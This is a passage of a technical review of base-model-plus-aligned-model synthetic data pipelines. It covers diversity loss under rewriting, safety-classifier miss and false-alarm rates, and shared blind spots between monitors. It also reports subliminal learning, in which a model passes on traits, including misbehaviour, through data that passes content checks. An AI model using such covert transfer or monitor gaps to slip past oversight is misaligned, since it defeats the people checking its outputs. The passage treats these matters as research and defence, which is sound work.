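Personas matched the base model's variety, but Zhu and colleagues attributed this to changes in the story, which was adapted to the persona while the underlying problem stayed much the same. Asking for many problems at once did fairly well. For synthetic emails, this method lowered GPT-4o's similarity from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350.

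*BARE* clearly has the best accuracy in the table, but it is also the only method that includes a rewrite. In the control, a rewrite by GPT-4o added about 13 points even to an aligned model's repetitive problems. *BARE* should therefore be compared with a method in which GPT-4o writes problems in batches and then corrects them one by one, but the paper does not test this.

The lead over prompting is also less certain on medical questions from PubMedQA. A chart in the paper shows 79% for the 8B base model with GPT-4o as refiner and 71% for GPT-4o alone, but the appendix lists 72% for the same combination of models.

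Prompting has improved since then. The most effective method in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) starts with a set of different outlines and has the model write up each one. On writing prompts, this raised GPT-5-mini's diversity score from 4.96 to 8.71 and its quality score from 8.59 to 8.73. Any new test of *BARE* should include a baseline of this kind.

### Where BARE did not win

The results on the other tasks are mixed. These are for drafts from the 70B models:

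| Task | Aligned model alone | Base model alone | *BARE*, Llama refiner | *BARE*, GPT-4o refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 55% | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| PubMedQA | 73% | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench (predicting test outputs) | 26.0% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.4% |
| Enron emails (spotting spam, F1 score) | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.771 | 0.846 |
| Newsgroup posts (naming the group) | 30% | 29% | 49% | 47% |

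The HotpotQA differences are not meaningful, because the test had only 100 questions and the standard error is about 5 points. On emails, rewriting by Llama produced worse data than either model's unedited output. The large improvement on newsgroups fits the case for variety well, because a classifier for 20 groups needs varied examples.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the refiner, arguing that a model that writes good data may be poor at improving another model's data. GPT-4o was a better refiner than Llama on HotpotQA, LiveCodeBench and emails, which supports their argument. It did far worse on PubMedQA, where a model trained on its rewrites scored 10 points lower than one trained on the raw drafts. The paper's description of GPT-4o as a consistently strong refiner leaves out this result.

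With the 8B models, *BARE* looks better. Its data came first on five of the six tasks and finished one point behind the raw base drafts on newsgroups. Small aligned models wrote fairly poor data on their own, and the 8B one failed completely on school maths, so *BARE* had weaker baselines to beat.

On LiveCodeBench, a coding task, the base model copied phrases from its examples, and rewriting did not remove the repetition. Average similarity was 0.477 before rewriting and 0.481 after, compared with 0.389 for the aligned model alone. A refiner that processes each draft separately cannot detect phrases repeated across drafts.

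### The same design at Ericsson

In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) adapted *BARE* to write questions and answers about power faults in mobile networks, where an invented fact could send an engineer to the wrong cabinet. Their version adds a search program that finds three relevant passages in technical documents. Qwen3-14B-Base drafts a question and answer from those passages, guided by three examples from a pool of 50 that experts had checked. The aligned Qwen3-8B then rewrites the pair using supporting passages.

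A filter then keeps a question-answer pair only if the question can be answered from the passages, the answer is based on them and addresses the question, and the technical terms also appear in them.

| | Base model only | Aligned model only | Base, then aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Pairs that passed the filter | 13 | 303 | 273 |
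| Share that passed | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Pairs generated per usable pair | 30 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

This is a rare direct comparison of filtering with rewriting. The filter accepted 3.4% of the original drafts and ten times that share after an aligned model rewrote them. Filtering alone is therefore hardly practical for a task this technical.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward both pipelines that contain the aligned model, because that model, Qwen3-8B, also did the grading, and judges tend to favor text like their own. The base model was also larger than the aligned one, so the columns differ in more than alignment.

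Rewriting the drafts reduced their variety somewhat. The combined pipeline's similarity of 0.47 lies 40% of the way from the base model's figure to the aligned model's, whereas in *BARE* the average similarity for maths problems did not rise at all. Shi and colleagues see the combination as the best balance and the aligned model as the practical choice for anyone who mainly wants the largest usable set. They do not count how many different faults or questions the 303 and 273 accepted pairs cover, which would settle the choice between the two.

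### Whether the variety survives

The claim that rewriting keeps variety rests mostly on average similarity before and after. These are the figures from Zhu and colleagues for the 70B drafts:

| Task | Aligned model alone | Base drafts | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Enron emails | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
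| Newsgroup posts | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 | 0.471 |

The claim holds up for maths. If the refiner had been replacing drafts with the problems it usually writes, the average should have moved towards the refiner's own 0.421, but it stayed near 0.31. For emails, though, Llama's rewriting removed more than half of the base model's lead in variety. GPT-4o's rewrites of newsgroup posts were more alike than the posts an aligned Llama writes unaided.

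An average like this also barely changes when rare ideas are lost. Suppose 980 of 1,000 drafts are ordinary, with an average similarity of 0.31 to one another, and 20 are odd, with a similarity of 0.15 to every other draft. The overall average is 0.304. If a refiner turns all 20 odd drafts into ordinary ones, the average rises only to 0.310, a smaller change than the 0.008 by which the maths average moved in practice.

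*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes a further complication with maths problems. Comparing a synthetic set with GSM8K's human-written problems mixes differences in writing style with differences in problem structure, so the paper's experiments use a synthetic reference set instead. Similarly, a problem about buses and one about hot dogs can have distant embeddings but contain the same sum. Zhu and colleagues made this point about personas, but it could also apply to some of the base model's lead.

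Another hint comes from their test of whether a judge can spot a synthetic entry among real ones. They call the judge's failure rate the "indistinguishability rate", and guessing would give 75%. Rewriting by Llama raised the rate on all six tasks, for example from 31% to 72% on PubMedQA, where the judge evidently found far fewer faults. On newsgroup posts it rose from 78% to 93%, well above chance, so the rewritten posts must have looked more normal to the judge than real ones did. Average similarity fell on the same task, so the posts apparently still covered different subjects but lost some of their roughness.

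### What aligned models do to text they revise

The studies that best measure the effects of this rewriting use human writing instead of base-model drafts. They are still relevant because a decent base-model draft imitates similarly unpolished human writing.

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) has the most detailed figures. Van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to revise 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and transcripts of spoken memories. He measured 13 features of style before and after revision, and all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common, and words like "because" became less common.

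One story began "We'd been friends since year 9" and described a breakup in long, breathless sentences. GPT-5.4 changed the opening to "We had been friends since Year 9" and divided the rest into tidy statements. The facts stayed the same, but the writer sounds older and calmer.

Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The vocabulary within each story became richer, though, by 53% on one measure. A pipeline builder who measures variety by counting distinct words could easily see it rise while the texts were becoming more alike.

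The wording of the request made only a limited difference. "Rewrite" and "improve" had similar average effect sizes, 1.16 and 1.11. An instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the effect by 32%, to 0.76. It prevented some of the embellishment but was much less effective at preserving features the models tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns.

These changes hardly affected the stories' sentence embeddings. The similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Van Nuenen concludes that the changes are mainly in form. That is reasonable for a single story, but a set of texts can lose a lot of variety through small changes if they all go in the same direction.

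Suppose rewriting adds the same new component to the vector of every draft, unrelated to anything in the drafts. If each rewrite has a similarity of $c$ to its own draft, the average similarity $s$ between drafts becomes

$$s' = 1 - c^2 (1 - s)$$

With $s = 0.313$, the base model's figure for maths, and $c = 0.90$, the result is 0.44, which is above the aligned model's 0.421. The rewrites would therefore lose all of the base model's advantage in variety, even though each one closely resembled its draft. For the Enron emails, a $c$ of 0.96 would be enough to explain the rise from 0.350 to 0.406.

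Some evidence suggests that the changes do share a direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Each student had written a second draft after receiving an expert's comments, and the researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. On a map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into an area that contained none of the human essays.

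Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When the students revised, the use of each part of speech typically changed by no more than 5%.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so America may not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America is not ready. A general revision of another essay turned a cautious summary of both sides into firm advocacy. Such changes would do more damage than extra commas in a pipeline that uses a base model to collect different opinions.

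Abdulhai and colleagues studied essays on one topic and used small, fast models, so larger models may well preserve meaning better. Van Nuenen tested much stronger models, and his results make a similar gain in preserving style seem unlikely.

Reversing the order does not work well either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to fit their own style. Their edits added some variety, but the results remained closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. Late edits by people are apparently too light to restore variety, which a model's late edits often remove.

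### Light repair and free rewriting

Much therefore depends on how far the refiner may go. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, give a definition that works well for light repair. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if text $y$ is acceptable and 0 if not, and let $\Delta(x, y)$ be the distance between draft $x$ and its replacement. The refiner should look for

$$\min_y \Delta(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(y) = 1$$

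A draft that is already acceptable then stays unchanged. Free rewriting drops the distance term, so the refiner can return any acceptable text, including its own default.

The team used this approach to remove personal data from real text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on more than 20,000 sentences, many of which contained numbers that only looked like personal data, such as a measurement with as many digits as an identity number. The model removed 99% of the personal data, against 53% for a commercial detector. Its precision was 80%, so about one in five of the numbers it altered were harmless. Smaller models caught nearly as much but had much lower precision. Even a strong model with a narrow task therefore changes more than it should. Jiang and colleagues report, however, that the refined data was as diverse as large web datasets.

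An invented summer trip shows the difference on an odd draft with one mistake in it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Base-model draft | Eat pie at nine county fairs in western Iowa and rank them in a notebook. Start in Sioux City, Nebraska. Skip the rides. |
| Light repair | Eat pie at nine county fairs in western Iowa and rank them in a notebook. Start in Sioux City, Iowa. Skip the rides. |
| Free rewrite | Discover the charm of western Iowa's county fairs! Starting in Sioux City, enjoy local food, thrilling rides and fun for the whole family. |

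The free rewrite is accurate, and an embedding model would probably place it close to the draft, since both are about fairs in western Iowa. But it drops the draft's main idea, the pie ranking, and even recommends the rides. If a refiner did this to forty drafts, the list would still name forty places but describe much the same family outing at each.

The *BARE* instruction falls between these two. It tells the model to keep the theme but also to bring the style closer to the examples, which makes every draft more like the same few texts. This is sensible for maths problems, where uniform formatting helps and a bland style doesn't matter. For stories or opinions, it would explicitly tell the model to produce the loss of style that the revision studies found.

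Polish also does harm in simulated users, which developers use to test chatbots, because real users write vague and untidy messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents UserLM-8b, a model that plays the user's side of a conversation. Over repeated runs of the same task, its conversations differed more in wording than those in which GPT-4o played the user, and the chatbot under test did worse with it. UserLM-8b's variety comes from training on real conversations. The same is true of most of the specialised simulators that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses as baselines, such as SFTUser-14B. The others are ordinary aligned models prompted to act like a user. None of these simulators uses an aligned model to rewrite a base model's drafts.

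Instructions only partly restrain a refiner, so a builder could restrict what it can do. The aligned model could return a list of faulty phrases with a replacement for each, and a program could make just those substitutions. Drafts that need more than a few substitutions would go to the filter. This method would have fixed the Iowa trip by changing one word, but it would not suit a maths problem whose whole solution is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested it on base-model drafts.

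Van Nuenen's matching test is also easy to adapt. A tester could shuffle the rewrites of fifty drafts, black out place names and other obvious clues, and ask someone to match each rewrite to its draft by the idea it contains. Rewrites that nobody can match have probably lost what the base model contributed.

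## Keeping unsafe text out of the results

The fourth premise, that the second stage removes unsafe text, is only partly true. In recent tests, good safety classifiers caught roughly 80% to 90% of harmful answers, so if the base model often writes harmful drafts, some will still get through. A classifier also can't detect when a draft repeats private or copied text from the training data. A stricter check removes more harmful drafts, but also more of the unusual, legitimate drafts that the pipeline is meant to find.

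### Four kinds of fault

A base model's draft can be incoherent, false, harmful, or a copy of private or protected text. These invented drafts show how much a reader can detect from the draft alone:

| Fault | Draft | Can a reader detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Bring the lake to Tuesday and paddle it twice | Yes |
| Falsehood | Ferries to Isle Royale run all winter | Only by knowing or looking up the facts |
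| Harmful content | Drink from any mountain stream, the cold kills the germs | Usually, though it can depend on context |
| Private or copied text | Ring Dan Hollis on his mobile for the cabin key | No |

An aligned model that reads the last draft cannot tell whether the base model invented Dan Hollis or memorised him from a web page. Finding out requires a search of the training data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a tool called Infini-gram to count exact phrases in pretraining data, and a similar search could find copied sentences. But most developers keep their data private. The practical alternative is to remove all personal details, real or invented, with a refiner like the one Jiang and colleagues tested, since a description of a summer trip loses little without a phone number.

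Developers also try to prevent copying when they prepare the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated. Beam's developers also removed sensitive personal information and sexually explicit content.

General toxicity filters let unsafe text through. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety classifiers on 257,210 web sentences that four common pretraining filters had not removed. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama-Guard marked as unsafe, 34% were privacy cases. The four filters look for hate, toxicity and sexual terms, so they were unlikely to catch private details such as a home address.

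### How often base models write harmful text

Maini and colleagues tested base models by turning known harmful requests into unfinished texts and having models with 1.7 billion parameters complete them. A model with standard pretraining wrote a harmful completion 44% of the time. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, the rate fell to nearly zero.

That protection weakened when the team then fine-tuned the model on harmless school maths, and it again complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Anyone who fine-tunes an aligned model to make a better filter or refiner should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

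Other tests show a similar gap. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 11.9 points, a version with SFT scored 64.0 and the fully aligned version scored 53.1.

Base models sometimes refuse harmful instructions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports refusals or cautionary wording from newer Qwen and Olmo 3 base models.

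Base models may refuse harmful instructions because recent pretraining data contains chatbot transcripts, or because developers filtered it for safety. This probably accounts for some of the refusals, but LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones of its chat version.

How often a base model refuses harmful instructions depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test reported in a comment on the post, the Pythia 12B base model refused 13% of harmful instructions when the prompt opened with only "User" and "Assistant" labels. With an added sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Document-style prompts, such as a list headed "Forty summer trips", don't include an assistant who could refuse, so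 a pipeline that uses them shouldn't count on refusals.

All these rates come from prompts that invite harm. An ordinary request for trips or poems should produce far less unsafe text, but the rate for one prompt doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining could make a model less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but its answers to prompts could still be toxic. A builder therefore has to measure the rate for the pipeline's own prompt. If a careful reader finds nothing unsafe in 300 random drafts, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time.

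### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove harmful documents before pretraining, which works well for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining set. The filtered models performed poorly on the subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training on it, and matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

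The filtered models could still use the information the developer had removed when it appeared in their prompt. A pipeline that adds retrieved passages to the base model's prompt, as Ericsson's does, could therefore reintroduce it.

Filtering works much less well against general tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the text they had rated safest, the finished model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, up from 38.8%. Adding material lowered the rate, to 33.6% with harmful web pages rewritten as educational text, 25.1% with added examples of refusals, and 20.0% with added moral lessons. These models had been safety-tuned and then fine-tuned on maths. In the base model, the full set of safety measures cut harmful completions from 44% to 11%.

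O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because detailed science comes from a small share of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, whereas being abusive takes no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Timing may also matter, since models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) were safest when these interventions began at the start of pretraining, at least with a sampling method that steers away from harmful continuations.

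The model that proposes text in a pipeline may benefit from clean training data, while the model that filters it needs training examples of what it should catch. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an abusive forum. More 4chan made the base model more toxic but also better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount made it easier to steer away from toxic output. The models were very small, and larger ones may learn to recognise abuse from fewer examples.

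### How much unsafe text gets through

Suppose a share $u$ of the drafts is unsafe. The filter misses a share $m$ of the unsafe drafts and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the safe ones. Out of $N$ drafts, $Nu$ are unsafe and $Num$ of those pass. Another $N(1-u)$ are safe, of which $N(1-u)(1-f)$ pass. $N$ cancels, and the unsafe share of the accepted drafts is

$$\frac{um}{um + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

If 5% of drafts are unsafe, and the filter misses 2% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of safe drafts, the unsafe share of accepted drafts is 0.001 / 0.856, or about 0.12%. That is about 12 unsafe drafts in every 10,000 accepted.

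Published error rates are much higher. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on answers from four models, two of which had been altered to stop refusing. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance, missing 10.6% of the unsafe answers and flagging 14.8% of the safe ones. Several well-known classifiers, including WildGuard and Llama-Guard 4, missed far more than they wrongly flagged, while Google's ShieldGemma wrongly flagged more than it missed.

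Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report results for their own small classifier on 12,347 answers from six benchmarks. Overall it missed 19.5% of the unsafe answers and flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. Its average score on the benchmarks was level with those of the best larger classifiers in the comparison, so these errors are fairly typical of good current systems. The last two columns of the table put the published rates into the formula:

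| Classifier and test | Missed | False alarms | Unsafe per 10,000 accepted, if 1% of drafts are unsafe | If 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 2% | 10% | 2 | 12 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B on *TRACE* | 10.6% | 14.8% | 13 | 65 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, all six benchmarks | 19.5% | 14.3% | 23 | 118 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, XSTest answers only | 6.4% | 5.4% | 7 | 35 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, WildGuardTest only | 30.1% | 4.9% | 32 | 164 |

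One classifier's results differ almost fivefold between the last two rows, so a builder can't look up a miss rate and assume it applies to a new task.

The result depends mainly on $u$ and $m$. When few drafts are unsafe, the formula is close to $um/(1-f)$, so a prompt that halves the number of unsafe drafts helps about as much as a classifier that misses half as many. Improving the prompt is usually easier.

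Even when few unsafe drafts get through, a longer list is more likely to include at least one. If 5% of forty drafts are unsafe, the chance that at least one unsafe draft gets through is 4% at the illustrative rates, 19% at YuFeng-XGuard's and 32% at HaloGuard's overall rates.

Removing duplicates raises the unsafe share for the same reason it raises the share of junk. At YuFeng-XGuard's rates, about 810 safe drafts and 5 unsafe ones out of every 1,000 would pass the filter. If the safe drafts contain only 100 different ideas and the unsafe ones are all different, the unsafe share rises from 0.65% to about 5%. The closer check of the shortened list should therefore cover safety too.

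### Why errors rise on unusual drafts

A classifier is most reliable on text that resembles its labelled training examples, but a base model is used in these pipelines to produce text that differs from them. Lenin and colleagues trained their English classifier on answers that other models had written to requests, while a base model's drafts may look like diary entries, adverts or forum arguments. The benchmarks also consist of answers to requests, so the published error rates may well be too low for base-model drafts, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

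A classifier can miss far more harmful text in one language than in another. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi, although its training data included both languages.

Lenin and colleagues also tested their classifier on 332 pairs of answers they wrote, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. The first version got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It flagged both answers in 46% of pairs and neither in 40%, which means its output depended mostly on the prompt. In nearly all of its unsafe training examples, the harm began with the first word, so training did little to make the classifier use the rest of the answer. Training it further on matched answers and averaging the resulting model with the original cut false alarms by 38%.

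This shortcut would be especially bad in a pipeline, where every draft answers the same prompt. If that prompt asks for summer trips, a classifier that reacts mostly to the prompt will pass nearly everything, including the advice to drink from any stream. Adding a few unsafe drafts to a batch would reveal the problem quickly.

### What false alarms remove

False alarms would cost little if they fell evenly, since the pipeline could simply draw more drafts. They fall more heavily on text about sensitive subjects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows this at several settings of two classifiers, one used as supplied and one with extra training. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous:

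| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary chats | Harmful requests caught | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 1% | 24% | 0.4% |
| As supplied | 10% | 68% | 11.2% |
| With extra training | 1% | 89% | 9.4% |
| With extra training | 10% | 98% | 46.1% |

The classifier with extra training catches far more harmful requests, but when set to flag the same 1% of ordinary chats, it wrongly flags nearly a tenth of the XSTest requests. Loosening its threshold to catch another 9% of the harmful requests makes it wrongly flag almost half of the XSTest requests. These results are for requests rather than finished drafts, but a pipeline that filters drafts faces the same choice between missing harmful text and discarding safe text.

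Filtering is likely to remove good dark fiction, because a crime story and a real threat can use many of the same words, and a classifier may react to the words. Lenin and colleagues found false alarms in harmless everyday text that used "crack" for a pastry, "shoot" for photography and "kill the lights". A murder scene is even more likely to be flagged.

Writing about minorities is also at risk. Stranisci and colleagues compared how often three classifiers flagged web sentences that mention transgender or cisgender people:

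| | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |

With Qwen3Guard as the filter, a sentence about transgender people would be 56% as likely to pass as one about cisgender people. All these sentences had already set off at least one pretraining filter, so the flagging rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text. Some of the flagged sentences were presumably abusive, but two linguistics students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the classifiers flagged. The sample included extra cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, which probably raised that figure. One sentence the students would have kept described how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing about sex.

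Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. This is the most extreme figure in the study, and it should be treated with more caution than the others. A simple list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic pages.

Filters also have trouble with dialect. Stranisci and colleagues cite Draetta and others, who studied systems that misclassify slurs reclaimed by queer speakers, and Dorn and others, who found that harm detection was least accurate on text by the communities it was meant to protect. A base model can write in many such voices, and a filter with these errors would remove that text more often than standard prose.

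The classifier's categories also matter in a pipeline that collects opinions. Among web sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe labels were for politically sensitive topics. Filtering out that category may suit a customer-service chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose of asking a base model for minority views.

A builder can reduce these losses by choosing the rules the filter applies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral are classifiers that take a written policy from the user. A policy for fiction could allow violence but forbid working instructions for a weapon. A builder can also send flagged drafts to a person instead of deleting them. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, that person would read about six of every forty safe drafts.

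### Blind spots that two models share

Adding a second classifier helps less if it misses many of the same unsafe drafts as the first. Suppose both have YuFeng-XGuard's error rates, and a draft must pass both. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1.1% of the unsafe drafts, and the unsafe share falls from 65 to 8 in 10,000, but false alarms rise from 15% to 27%. If half of the unsafe drafts that one misses also get past the other, the unsafe share falls only to 38 in 10,000.

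The same reasoning applies when a base model proposes text and an aligned model filters it. If a base model repeats a popular myth about snake bites because the myth was common in its training data, an aligned model made from it was trained on the same text and may fail to flag the advice. Alignment changes how a model answers far more than it changes what the model learned from that text. A model whose developer removed most toxic text from the training data may likewise be worse at recognising the little it still produces, as the 4chan experiment suggests.

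Direct evidence about base-model pipelines is missing. The closest result is the one stated in the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The 24% catch rate in the earlier table comes from 105 requests that the model had answered, where a separate check matters most. Extra training raised the rate to 89%, so the weakness isn't inherent.

As with judges, using a filter from another model family may help, but it can still share some errors. WildGuard is built on a Mistral model, ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and HaloGuard on a small Qwen model, so HaloGuard would be a questionable choice for checking Qwen drafts. MD-Judge is built on a Mistral model and Qwen3Guard on Qwen, yet Stranisci and colleagues found that their verdicts had an agreement of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard's agreement with each of them was only 0.30 to 0.34. Stranisci and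 colleagues link this to the lists of harms the classifiers use, which were similar for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while Llama-Guard's came from Meta's own usage policy.

### Rewriting as a safeguard

A refiner can repair harmful drafts that a filter would delete. Maini and colleagues used an aligned Llama model to rewrite harmful web pages as educational text, which made harmful phrases much rarer. One page, a caption for a 1920 postcard of a lynching, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The new text is safer but completely different, so a collection of historical captions would have lost the original caption.

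Rewriting does less to fix the other faults. It breaks up copied sentences but may keep the private facts in them. It can also make a dangerous suggestion more convincing. "Swim above the waterfall" looks reckless in a rough draft but much less so in a well-written paragraph about hidden pools. The safety check should come after the rewrite, since a refiner can also introduce new mistakes.

Using the results to train another model, as in *BARE*, carries a further risk. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues on what they call subliminal learning. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than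 before. In another version, a model trained to misbehave passed on some of its misbehavior through numbers alone.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with faithful paraphrases, which are close to what a careful refiner produces. They started with 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased them, either with or without an instruction to love a certain animal. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.

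They repeated the test for dolphins and eagles with sentences that criticised the animal. The table shows the increase in percentage points over a model trained on the neutral paraphrases:

| Animal the paraphrasing model loved | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
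| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Models trained on paraphrases of sentences calling dolphins vicious still developed a stronger preference for dolphins. A content check would have found almost nothing wrong, since a second judge rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases. However, the effect was strong for only two of five animals, and a preference for dolphins is very different from a harmful trait.

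The experiment shows that a model can pass on its own trait when it rewrites someone else's sentences. Those sentences carried no such trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral refiner would remove a trait from a biased model's drafts.

Other researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced it with paraphrases that passed on a liking for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two Llama 3 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. In their experiments with number sequences, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model.

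The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty system prompt. They couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues used, so it's unclear whether the paraphrase result has the same cause.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from pairs in which the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it have the same starting point. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. In a pipeline with a filter, the base model writes the final words, so the risk is greatest when a developer trains that base model, or one made from it, on the results. In a pipeline with a refiner, the refiner writes most of the final words, so the risk is greatest when the developer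 trains a copy of the refiner. The main *BARE* tests trained a model that was not a copy of the refiner.

This is a risk for a developer who trains on the list of summer trips, not for someone who only reads it. The developer can choose a refiner with a different starting point, record which model wrote each example, and test the refiner itself for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues recommend the last two because inspecting the text isn't enough.

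## Other ways to get varied and reliable output

Someone who wants ten different summer trips can ask an aligned model for a list of ten, which recovers a good deal of the variety that alignment removed. A base model can add more, either in a two-stage pipeline or by taking turns with the aligned model within a single answer. Taking turns requires about twice as long as an ordinary answer but probably wastes fewer drafts than the pipeline. The results still need to be checked with any of these methods.

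### Where the two models agree

Two models can write an answer together only if each can continue the other's text. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how closely the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B match. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were over words of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry", and they were concentrated near the start of the answer.

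This is compatible with the large gap in variety between the two kinds of model. A 100-token answer has about 22 positions where the base model's first choice would differ, and an early difference can change everything after it. The measure also leaves out the probability each model gives its first choice. For example, both models might rank "Yellowstone" first after "Visit", the chat model with a probability of 0.95 and the base model with 0.2. The measure counts this as agreement, but sampling from the base model would produce something else four times out of five.

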